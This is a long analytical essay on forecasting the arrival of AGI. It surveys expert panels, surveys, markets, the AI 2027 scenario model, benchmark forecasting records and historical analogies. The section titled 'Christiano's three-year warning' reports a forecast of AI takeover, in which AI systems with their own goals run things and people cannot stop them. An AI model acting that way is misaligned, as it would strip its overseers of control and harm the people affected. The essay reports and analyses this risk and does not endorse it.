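The argument is strongest for what happens after AGI. MacIntyre imagined computers that could simulate a wide range of human behaviour, and argued that they would be no better than people at predicting their own radically new ideas. If AI systems take over research, their makers will be trying to predict discoveries that neither they nor the systems have made. Recursive self-improvement could therefore make the future harder to predict even if forecasters knew when it would begin.

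### The safe uncertainty fallacy

People often infer that because nobody knows when AGI will come, it is a long way off. In his Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to Cowen, Scott Alexander calls the general mistake the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. When you have no idea when something will happen, he writes, "sometimes the answer turns out to be 'soon'". He thinks people made this mistake about AI timelines for years, until AI progressed faster after 2017 than most people expected.

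Alexander tries three ways of making Cowen's argument work, using the example of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth:

- Inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so without strong evidence people should assume that AI won't. But nobody has a record of past starships to consult, and the choice of comparison decides the answer. A hundred or so major inventions have left humanity alive, while more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors.
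- There are many possible outcomes, so each is unlikely. But people could make the starship look safe simply by thinking up more harmless reasons for its visit.
- Without proof, people should set the probability at zero. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, some doctors treated the lack of evidence that the virus spread between people as evidence that it didn't.

The same replies apply to dates. AGI is unlikely to arrive in 2031 or in any other single year, but we can't infer from this whether it will arrive within ten years.

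Alexander is a little unfair to Cowen, who had other arguments besides uncertainty. Cowen argued that the long period without radical change was ending anyway, that AI could help with other dangers, and that if Americans waited, they might get a Chinese version instead. These are real arguments, but they are also predictions, and it is not obvious how someone who is radically agnostic about the future can justify them.

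Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty assigns a probability of 50% to a statement about which you know nothing. This rule also gives inconsistent results when applied to dates. It would give 50% to AGI first arriving in the 2030s, 50% to the 2040s and 50% to the 2050s, which adds up to 150% even though AGI can first arrive in only one of those decades. Forecasting a date, early or late, requires evidence about trends, obstacles or comparable cases, and the less evidence people have, the more widely they should spread their estimates.

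This applies equally to people who are sure that AGI is far away. In 2025, one of the effective altruist sceptics endorsed Deutsch's point that knowing a future technology is equivalent to inventing it, yet put the chance of AGI within seven years at well below 0.1%. If the chance were the same every year, 0.1% over seven years would mean an average wait of about 7,000 years. The chance need not be constant, and the sceptic had reasons for the low figure, including the time it would take to find a successor to language models and turn it into a working system, but the figure is still a very confident forecast.

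Some of the supporting evidence also went out of date quickly. The sceptic pointed out that language models had made no new scientific discovery, and expected them to fail at a video game they had never seen. Within a year, Astra had helped to prove a new result about prime numbers and had learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need. These achievements don't make Astra an AGI, but they do show that a list of things AI can't do yet is too weak to support odds of a thousand to one.

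Evans argues that nobody can know, but he also ends with a forecast about the nature of AI. By default, he writes, language models will follow earlier waves of AI and become "just" more software and more automation, with some pain and scandal along the way. He says he prefers this answer. He bases the forecast on what happened to earlier technologies, since the theory he asks for does not exist.

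## The view that AGI can be forecast, within wide margins

People who forecast AGI usually give probabilities for a range of dates. They can't calculate these from past cases, as an insurer does for house fires, because there is no record of past AGIs. They rely instead on the opinions of people who build AI, the judgement of people who have forecast other things well, betting prices, and models that extend measured trends.

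### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The method depends on experts knowing where their field is going, or on superforecasters' skill carrying over to questions about the distant future. Superforecasters have mostly shown that skill on questions that resolve within a few years.

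All three groups answered the panel's eighth wave of questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains the two-part question about AGI. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it happened at all. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

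The median expert gave the first part an 80% probability. For the second, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave the first part 80%, and their median year for the second was 2047.

So it is a little misleading to say that experts expect AGI by 2050, since that date leaves out the 20% chance that no majority will recognise AGI this century. Including it gives:

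chance by a given year = 0.8 × chance by that year if it happens before 2100

That makes the overall chance 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, probably in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two parts may have come from different people.

In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. The comparable figure from the 2026 panel is a little over 40%. The questions differ, but much of the increase probably reflects a real change in opinion. The 2026 panel answered four months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so its forecasts don't take that release into account.

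The experts also disagree with one another a great deal. In a paper on the panel's earlier waves, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, divided the variation in expert forecasts into two parts:

total variation = each expert's own uncertainty + disagreement between experts

Across all the questions, disagreement among the experts about the central forecast made up about half of the total variation. The rest would remain even if they agreed on a central forecast.

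### Forecasting a vote

The panel's question is about what panellists will say, so the institute can settle it without deciding what intelligence means. But someone who expects AGI in 2045 and expects colleagues to take five years to admit it should answer 2050. The arguments over Astra suggest such a delay is quite possible.

The institute itself once confused a forecast of votes with a forecast of events. In an earlier wave it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match. The average expert said 23% for "rapid". *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the institute's report presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress. The institute then corrected the wording, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel's announcement.

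The survey answers don't show how likely most panellists are to choose "rapid", because different beliefs can produce the same expected share of votes. If everyone is certain that the evidence in 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid" whatever happens, the expected share is 23% and the chance of a majority is zero. If everyone instead believes there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel votes for "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will, the expected share is still 23%, but the chance of a majority is also 23%.

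*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) also criticizes the descriptions, arguing that even the "slow" scenario was AGI or close to it, so respondents could not choose a future with much less progress. People often take the options on a form as a guide to what is reasonable, so these options could make fast progress seem normal. The eighth wave's AGI question avoids both problems because respondents give the probability of a majority and do not choose between scenarios.

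### How wording moves the date by decades

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The survey produced a date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of occupations.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The second milestone, automating all occupations, should therefore come no later than automating all tasks, but the forecasts put it 69 years later. AI Impacts told respondents to both questions to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption, so the gap shouldn't reflect the time businesses would need to put the machines to work, though people often explain it that way. A difference in caution between the two groups is also unlikely to explain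 it, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random and hundreds of researchers answered each.

The survey's organisers said they did not know the reason. Respondents may have associated "task" with something short and well defined, such as translating a page, and "occupation" with more varied work, such as a surgeon handling unpredictable cases. The order of the questions may also matter. Before forecasting full automation, respondents considered particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of the hardest case, they would probably give a later date for all occupations.

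Forecasts also tend to be later when respondents are given fixed years and asked for probabilities than when they are given fixed probabilities and asked for years. AI Impacts asked some respondents each way. The organisers then fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, not a typical researcher's answer. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the task and occupation answers and showing the middle half of individual curves. This represents the spread more accurately, but combining two inconsistent answers doesn't reveal which of them the researchers believe.

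Dates from these surveys also change quickly. A year earlier, before most respondents had used ChatGPT, the same question about tasks had produced a date of 2060. That 13-year shift is large, but much smaller than the effect of asking about occupations instead of tasks.

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. Someone who gave that answer could still expect AGI by 2030, since a missing idea may come soon. It is also unclear whether later improvements, such as much more reinforcement learning and better memory software, count as scaling up the approaches of early 2025. The survey is evidence that most researchers expected AGI to need something new, which is a reason to give forecasts wider margins and, for many people,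 later dates.

### Markets and forecasting sites

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens. A price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%, assuming that people who know better will trade until they have corrected the price.

This assumption is weaker for distant events, because a contract ties up the buyer's money. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by a date 20 years away, the contract pays only on that date, and buyers could safely earn 4% a year elsewhere. The contract is then worth:

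$0.80 / 1.04^20 ≈ $0.37

A reader who treated the price as a probability would conclude that AGI was unlikely. Some buyers may also doubt that a dollar will be worth much to them after AGI, which would lower the price further.

Metaculus, a forecasting site where people compete mainly for reputation, avoids the problem of forecasters having a stake in the answer. In December 2024 its users' median date for the first general AI was 2031, about two decades before the 2026 panel's, even though the site's question was harder in one way: the system had to be able to assemble a model car if given a suitable robot body. The gap is probably due more to who answers than to the definition, because people who choose to forecast AGI on Metaculus tend to follow AI closely and may already expect it soon. The Metaculus figure is also two years old.

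Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus cover only a few questions of general interest, and that users try to win by exploiting the rules for settling them. This is a particular danger with AGI, because a bet on AGI can become a bet on the wording of those rules. Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to unusual ones. Questions about AGI are unusual in several ways, so it would be premature to rely on an AI forecaster to answer them.

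### AI 2027 and its revisions

A scenario model uses measured trends to project what would follow, including how AI might speed up its own development. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander also wrote the reply to Cowen about safe uncertainty. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and started again. The published version has two endings, one where developers slow down and another where they race.

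The title led many people to think that the writers expected AGI in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecast's median can be later than its most likely year. If the chance of AGI arriving is 5% in 2026, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030, when the total reaches 50%.

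Kokotajlo and several of the co-authors publish revisions through their organisation, the AI Futures Project. These are Kokotajlo's own forecasts, as given in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and later updates:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Median 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | Median end of 2029 |
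| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 |
| January 2026 | AGI | Median December 2030 |
| April 2026 | AI that replaces a company's programmers | Median mid-2028, moved from late 2029 |
| August 2026 | AI that replaces a company's AI researchers | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI that replaces a company's AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |

The table covers different milestones, so it doesn't track a single forecast, but Kokotajlo's timelines clearly lengthened during 2025 and shortened during 2026. Some of the change came from the modelling rather than from news about AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

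The AI Futures Project described a simple version of its method in August 2026. Let u be the factor by which AI currently speeds up programmers, U the factor at which a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI, and d the time that u − 1 takes to double. The wait is then:

wait = d × log₂( (U − 1) / (u − 1) )

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. This gives a wait of about 21 months, or a date around May 2028. The date depends far more on the current speed-up than on the required one. Requiring a speed-up of 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months, but starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest believable current speed-up, would delay the date to about spring 2030. The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, although the full model lets it change.

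By November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

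All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Their various extrapolations roughly agree, placing the first milestone between early 2027 and mid-2028, but much of the evidence behind them comes from one company and from its employees' estimates of their own productivity. If those estimates are too high, several of the methods will be wrong together.

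This group and the expert panel disagree mainly about how strongly AI will accelerate AI research. Definitions alone don't explain the gap between their forecasts. AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental tasks is a higher standard than the panel's 90th-percentile professional, apart from the panel's limit on cost. Yet Lifland and colleagues give it at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the panel's figures imply about 20% for the lower standard by 2039. The panel answered before the METR report and did not assume full speed, but neither fact seems enough to explain so large a difference.

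The writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between them in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at not far below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. He notes that when progress is exponential, a small change in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way.

### Christiano's three-year warning

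Forecasts of AGI are easy to confuse with forecasts of what AGI might do. For example, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Paul Christiano opened a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Christiano helped invent the method of training language models on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would run things and people would be unable to stop them. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hoped that government action would lower it. He was forecasting a loss of control, which requires more than capable AI. The systems must also have goals that conflict with people's, and attempts to contain them must fail. The headline of *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) refers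 to a "three-year alarm bell", which readers could easily mistake for a forecast of AGI in three years.

A week later, he gave separate figures for the two events in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at maybe one in three if nobody slows down. He put the risk of takeover in the same year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.

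We can infer something from Christiano's warning about when he expects powerful AI. A takeover can't happen without systems capable of it, so a 50% chance of takeover within three years implies at least a 50% chance of such systems by then. But those systems might not meet a particular definition of AGI. For example, a system could be good enough at hacking, persuasion and planning to be extremely dangerous but cost too much to meet the expert panel's definition.

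### Forecasts that came too early

In 1965, the AI pioneer and economist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. That same year, the statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", which people now call superintelligence, in the 20th century.

Simon was wrong by decades. Good was wrong too, but he only called his prediction "more probable than not", so a single miss is weaker evidence against him. Both extrapolated from very early successes, with no measured trend towards human-level ability. Their errors are a good reason to distrust confidence based on a few impressive programs, but they are weak evidence about how well people can extend a trend they have measured.

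Some recent forecasts have also predicted advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five public predictions by September and marked four as missed. The four included Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. Five is a small sample, and the ledger picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be among the boldest.

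### Forecasts that came too late

Forecasts of test results, by contrast, have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and was more optimistic than most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, models soon reached the score that panellists had expected for the end of 2030.

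The largest error was about unsolved mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Murphy and colleagues found that their median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, came in September 2026.

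Some forecasts were about right or too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, forecasters expected 88% and the best model reached 80.9%. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far.

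Todd found that superforecasters and the public predicted the slowest progress, and that AI experts were more accurate. Company leaders usually predicted slightly too fast a pace, and what they promised in six months was better expected in six to eighteen. Superforecasters were probably cautious because they start from how often things have changed in the past, which is usually sensible but works badly when a trend speeds up. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd admits often guessing halfway between the old trend and the new one.

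### What past forecasts can show about AGI

If AGI hasn't arrived, the only dated forecasts that anyone can mark wrong are those that predicted it too early. A forecast of AGI by 1985 has had time to fail, for example, while it is too soon to judge a forecast for 2090. Simon's mistake therefore shows that confident early dates can fail, but not that people are generally too optimistic about AGI.

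The record on benchmarks doesn't have this problem, because people can see errors in both directions. But several wrong forecasts can come from the same mistake. If forecasters underestimated the results of ten tests because they all expected the faster trend to end, those errors shouldn't count as ten separate pieces of evidence. Forecasters could make the opposite mistake next time by assuming that the trend will continue.

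Past forecasting errors are not a reliable basis for correcting the AGI date, because different benchmarks imply different corrections. In August 2025 Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, a little over five years later. They reached 94% in about thirteen months, roughly five times as fast. Dividing the panel's 24-year wait for AGI by five would move the date from 2050 to about 2031, but a correction based on SWE-bench Verified would move it later. There is also no particular reason to expect progress on the remaining obstacles, such as lasting memory and reliability over weeks of work, to be as fast as progress on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

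The benchmark record justifies moving some probability towards earlier dates, especially for someone whose forecast assumed slow progress in mathematics or coding. It gives less reason to rule out late dates, because nobody has yet seen progress on a measured ability lead to AGI.

Even the arrival of AGI would only partly show who had forecast it well. If it arrives in 2030, that won't show that someone who gave that date a 20% chance was a bad forecaster, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. It would be much stronger evidence against the judgment of someone who gave it a 0.1% chance.

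## Comparisons with early toolmakers, gunpowder and later weapons

Surveys and trend models give such different dates for AGI that many people argue by comparison with older technologies instead. Someone who made stone tools or early weapons might have guessed correctly that weapons would keep getting deadlier. But they couldn't have pictured a tank or a missile, or said when anyone would build one, so they couldn't have done anything useful about it. People who use this comparison think anyone who worries about AGI today is in the same position.

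These comparisons combine two claims. The first is that a person can be right about a trend without knowing where or when it will lead. The second is that preparing for such a distant danger is a waste of time. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the second. People don't know which illness they will get, or when, but it is still sensible to save some money in case they get ill.

### Gunpowder, a tower of rocks and fire arrows

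Two detailed versions of the argument come from readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, Alexander criticised the economist Daron Acemoglu for arguing as if AI's current harms showed that it couldn't be dangerous later. He answered some of the comments in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*.

A reader called Dionysus imagined a military engineer in Constantinople in 1400. Gunpowder weapons had become more powerful, reliable and portable over the previous two centuries, and the engineer warns that they will soon be able to blow up whole cities. He wants a Gunpowder Safety Committee. Dionysus grants that the engineer is partly right, because nuclear weapons now exist and could end civilisation. But in 1400 nobody had discovered uranium or knew what an isotope was, so the committee could not have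 informed nuclear policy in the 20th century. A more reasonable engineer would worry about Ottoman cannon breaking through the city's walls. An Ottoman army with very large cannon took the city in 1453.

Another comment in the thread describes a Stone Age man who has piled up some rocks and then has a vision of the Burj Dubai skyscraper, now called the Burj Khalifa. He wrongly thinks he could build it by piling up far more rocks. The tower requires high-strength steel, algebra and theories of mechanics. Making the steel depends on the chemistry of iron ore, which at first seems unrelated to tall buildings.

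In an online discussion, a critic of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, similarly likened its work to tenth-century Chinese philosophers trying to make the Saturn V moon rocket safe using what they knew about fire arrows. A defender replied that the work was more like Chinese mathematicians studying calculus and gravity, which would have been difficult but much easier than making a rocket safe before anyone had designed it. That is a reasonable distinction, since a theory of gravity applies to every rocket. But the mathematicians would have needed some reason to choose calculus, and people working on AGI can't be sure they have chosen the right subject to study.

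A reader called Deiseach made a different argument, that present problems should come first whether or not anyone can foresee later ones. Deiseach compared this to dealing with an ordinary dog that is already biting you before worrying about a fifty-foot dog with three heads. Another reader replied that if the finest minds of a generation were breeding ever larger and toothier dogs, it would be reasonable to ask where this was leading.

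### A method for testing analogies

An argument from analogy uses known likenesses between two cases to conclude that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other. Counting the likenesses is a poor way to judge such arguments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example of why. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines. For instance, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that lines of the same length do too.

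The philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies in a table with a column for each case. Each row pairs similar features of the cases, and each column shows how the facts within one case are related. Hesse thought a good scientific analogy needs a causal relation in the familiar case, and that the new case must not lack anything essential to that relation. Physicists once modelled the spread of heat on the flow of fluids. On Hesse's account, the analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved.

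The psychologist Dedre Gentner also puts relations ahead of surface features. Water and electric current look nothing alike, but people can reason about a current by thinking about water flowing through pipes. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) gives tests for conclusions people draw this way. A conclusion must fit a consistent matching of the parts, must not contradict what people already know about the new case, and should be relevant to what they are trying to find out.

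The philosopher Paul Bartha starts with the relation that is supposed to produce the conclusion. There must be a clear connection in the familiar case between the likenesses and the further feature, and there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case. One of the encyclopedia's examples is from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does the cube have the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area? One proof for a rectangle with sides a and b uses the fact that a geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers:

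ab ≤ ((a + b) / 2)²

The perimeter fixes the right-hand side, and the two sides are equal only when a = b. The same fact about means holds for three numbers, so for a box with sides a, b and c:

(abc)² = (ab)(bc)(ca) ≤ ((ab + bc + ca) / 3)³

This time the surface area determines the right-hand side, and the two sides are equal only for a cube. The analogy works because every step of the proof has a counterpart in three dimensions. It doesn't depend on boxes looking like rectangles.

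These ideas suggest testing an analogy by listing the likenesses and differences, identifying the relation in the old case that leads to the conclusion, and checking whether that relation holds in the new case. This method can't guarantee a right answer. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that there is no universal formal scheme for reasoning by analogy, so people have to know the facts of each case. People also use many analogies only to show that an idea deserves investigation, which is a much weaker claim than a probability or a date.

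The rock tower is a good case for the method, because the comment gives a reason for its conclusion, that rock has the wrong material properties. A straight column of rock crushes its own base at a height of:

height = strength / (density × gravity)

Granite can bear a pressure of about 150 million pascals and has a density of about 2,700 kilograms per cubic metre, so a granite column could be about 5.7 kilometres tall before its own weight crushed its base. The Burj Khalifa is 828 metres tall, so weight alone would not stop a builder from matching it in granite. But wind bends a slender tower, which stretches one side, and stacked stones separate when stretched. The comment is therefore right about rocks, but only because of this one weakness. Most of the Burj Khalifa is concrete, an artificial stone, with steel bars inside to resist stretching. Someone who uses the rock tower as an argument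 against AGI should similarly say which weakness of current AI will prevent it, and why nothing developers can add would fix that weakness.

### Whether AI needs a science that hasn't begun

Here is the gunpowder comparison in a table like Hesse's:

| | Gunpowder weapons in 1400 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Two centuries of growing power, reliability and portability | Rapid gains on many benchmarks |
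| The fear | Weapons that destroy whole cities | AI that people can't control |
| Theory | None of atoms or of explosions | None of general intelligence |
| Evidence that the feared thing is possible | None | Human brains, on most views of intelligence |
| People trying to build it | None | Several very rich companies |
| Help from the existing technology | Gunpowder can't design anything | AI does some AI research |

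The likenesses are real, but they don't produce Dionysus's conclusion. The committee would have failed because the dangerous weapon needed a science that nobody had begun. Nuclear weapons get their energy from atomic nuclei, while gunpowder gets its energy from chemical reactions, and improving the chemistry could not have closed the gap. The Hiroshima bomb released about 6.3 × 10¹³ joules, and a kilogram of gunpowder releases about 3 million, so matching the bomb would have taken:

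6.3 × 10¹³ / (3 × 10⁶) = 2.1 × 10⁷ kilograms, or 21,000 tonnes of gunpowder

No army could have delivered that much explosive in one weapon. An engineer in 1400 who extrapolated from the trend in gunpowder would have been using the wrong trend to predict later weapons.

AI would be in the same position if AGI depended on a discovery as remote from today's research as nuclear physics was from medieval chemistry. There are some reasons to think it might. Nobody can explain why people are more generally intelligent than dogs, and models still don't keep learning after release the way people do. One programmer in the same discussion compared current learning methods to a tube of gunpowder, which can't reach space however much powder it holds, because reaching space takes a different kind of engine.

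Alexander thinks the path to AGI is fairly straight. He sees human brains as much like larger rat brains, which suggests that scaling up a basic working brain produces human intelligence. He describes the AI systems of the time as a "blob of learning-ability" that developers point at a problem and supply with data, and notes that this approach had worked for essays, music, pictures and games. But he accepts that people learn from far fewer examples than these systems do, and he thinks motivation and attention are most likely to need a real change of method.

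Developments since then mostly support Alexander. Models can now work on a single task for hours, which takes something like sustained attention, and developers achieved this mainly with reinforcement learning and ordinary software. The similarity between brains of different sizes is weaker evidence, because brains also differ in structure and elephants have larger brains than people.

Even people who expect language models to fail tend to have a successor in mind. In a discussion collected in *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*, Yarrow Bouchard cites a 2024 interview in which LeCun said that reaching human-level AI through his own research plan would take "at least a decade and probably much more". LeCun published the plan in 2022, and people are working on it. He may be far too optimistic about it, but the science has begun, whereas nobody in 1400 could have written even a bad plan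 for a nuclear weapon.

So the relation that makes the gunpowder case convincing probably doesn't hold for AI. AGI may well need a new idea, but that idea would more likely come from within existing computer science than from a field that doesn't exist yet. This weakens the suggestion that AGI is centuries away, but it could still take several decades.

One of Alexander's readers pointed out another important difference. A good enough neural network might help to invent a better one, whereas gunpowder could never help to invent the fission bomb. If AI can do part of the research, a missing idea is less of an obstacle than it was for weapon makers, who had to wait for people to make every discovery. How much this matters depends on how well AI does research that requires new ideas, not only how fast it writes code.

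### Rutherford and Szilard

People who worry about AI often prefer a comparison from 1933. That September, The Times reported a speech in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford, according to Hargittai (2023), said that anyone who looked for useful power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read the report and was thinking about it at a traffic light when he had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction.

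Rutherford's objection was reasonable for the method he was discussing. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* explains that the speech was about breaking up nuclei with accelerated protons, with only a brief mention of the recently discovered neutron. Firing protons at atoms uses far more energy than it yields, because most of them miss. Szilard realised that if a neutron could split an atom and the atom then released two neutrons, the process could keep itself going. If each split causes k more on average, the number of atoms that split in the nth round is:

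kⁿ

With k = 0.9, the reaction dies out. With k = 2, about 1.2 × 10²⁴ atoms split in the 80th round, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. A small change in k can therefore make the difference between a reaction that dies out and one that destroys a city, and we can't predict this by measuring the energy from one atom at a time.

Szilard didn't yet know of an element that would work. *Leo Szilard* (Bernstein, 1987) notes that his idea of a chain reaction came five years before the discovery of fission, nine years before the first self-sustaining reaction and 12 years before the bomb. Even after the discovery of fission, some of the best physicists doubted that it would lead to anything. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* (If Anyone Builds It), a page that accompanies a book about the danger of superintelligence, retells how Enrico Fermi responded to the idea with "Nuts!" When Isidor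 Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if people might die of it.

Rutherford was wrong because his objection covered the known ways of releasing nuclear energy but not one that nobody had thought of yet. An argument that language models can't lead to AGI could easily have the same gap, since another method might. But it doesn't follow that another method exists, or that anyone will find it soon. Physicists in 1933 also had an advantage that AI researchers lack, because they already knew from theory and measurement that nuclei hold vast amounts of energy and were missing only a way to release it.

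Stories like this one also survive because the expert turned out to be wrong, which matters when they are used as evidence. People rarely retell the occasions when an eminent scientist dismissed an invention and it never appeared. The details of this story come largely from Szilard's later recollections, and writers disagree about them. To take a minor example, the American Nuclear Society places the walk in the afternoon, while Richard Rhodes, quoted by the nuclear history blog Restricted Data, places it in the morning.

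There was also a long period between Constantinople's position and Szilard's. *Don't Worry* dates the idea that a nuclear reaction could blow up the world to the earliest years of the 20th century. H. G. Wells's 1914 novel described "atomic bombs" that aeroplanes dropped on cities. Nobody at the time could have built one, and Wells, who didn't know the mechanism, wrongly imagined bombs that went on exploding for days. But he was right about the size of the danger three decades before Hiroshima. The toolmaker comparison leaves out this intermediate position, in which people know enough to worry but not enough to draw a design. Present knowledge of AGI seems closer to it than to the position of an engineer in 1400.

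### The problem of choosing a comparison

Alexander's main reply to Dionysus was the one he later made to Cowen, that the choice of comparison determines the answer. To show this, he used Constantinople to support the opposite conclusion. If the present harms of AI are like fireworks that keep people awake, and future AI is like the Ottoman cannon, then the people worrying about future AI are right. Dionysus gets a different answer only by treating the present harms as the cannon and future AI as the nuclear weapon. Alexander joked that perhaps everyone should worry only about medium-term risks, so that they could accuse one side of worrying about fireworks and the other of worrying about nuclear weapons.

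Forecasters call this the problem of choosing a reference class, the set of past cases that they treat as similar to the one in hand. The choice can matter far more than any later calculation. From the year 1400 to the first nuclear weapon was 545 years, and from Szilard's idea it was 12. Suppose, for illustration, that each figure is the average wait for a breakthrough that is equally likely to come in any year. The chance of a breakthrough within ten years is then about 2% on the gunpowder comparison and 57% on the Szilard comparison. Someone who is unsure which applies can combine them:

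chance = w × 2% + (1 − w) × 57%

Here w is the weight on gunpowder. A weight of 50% gives a chance of about 29%, and a weight of 90% gives about 7%. The value of w has to come from evidence about AI, since neither comparison helps determine it. These percentages are not forecasts of AGI, because a single case is almost useless for estimating an average wait.

Psychological research suggests that people choose comparisons badly. Gentner describes a study in which people had to make a persuasive case about a situation that resembled the plot of a popular film they had seen. When the situation also looked like the film on the surface, 70% thought of the film and used it, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. Someone who already thinks of AI as a weapon will probably think of gunpowder and nuclear bombs, even if AI's development most closely resembles that of a technology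 that doesn't look dangerous. Gentner adds that people get better at recalling cases with similar relations as they become expert in a field.

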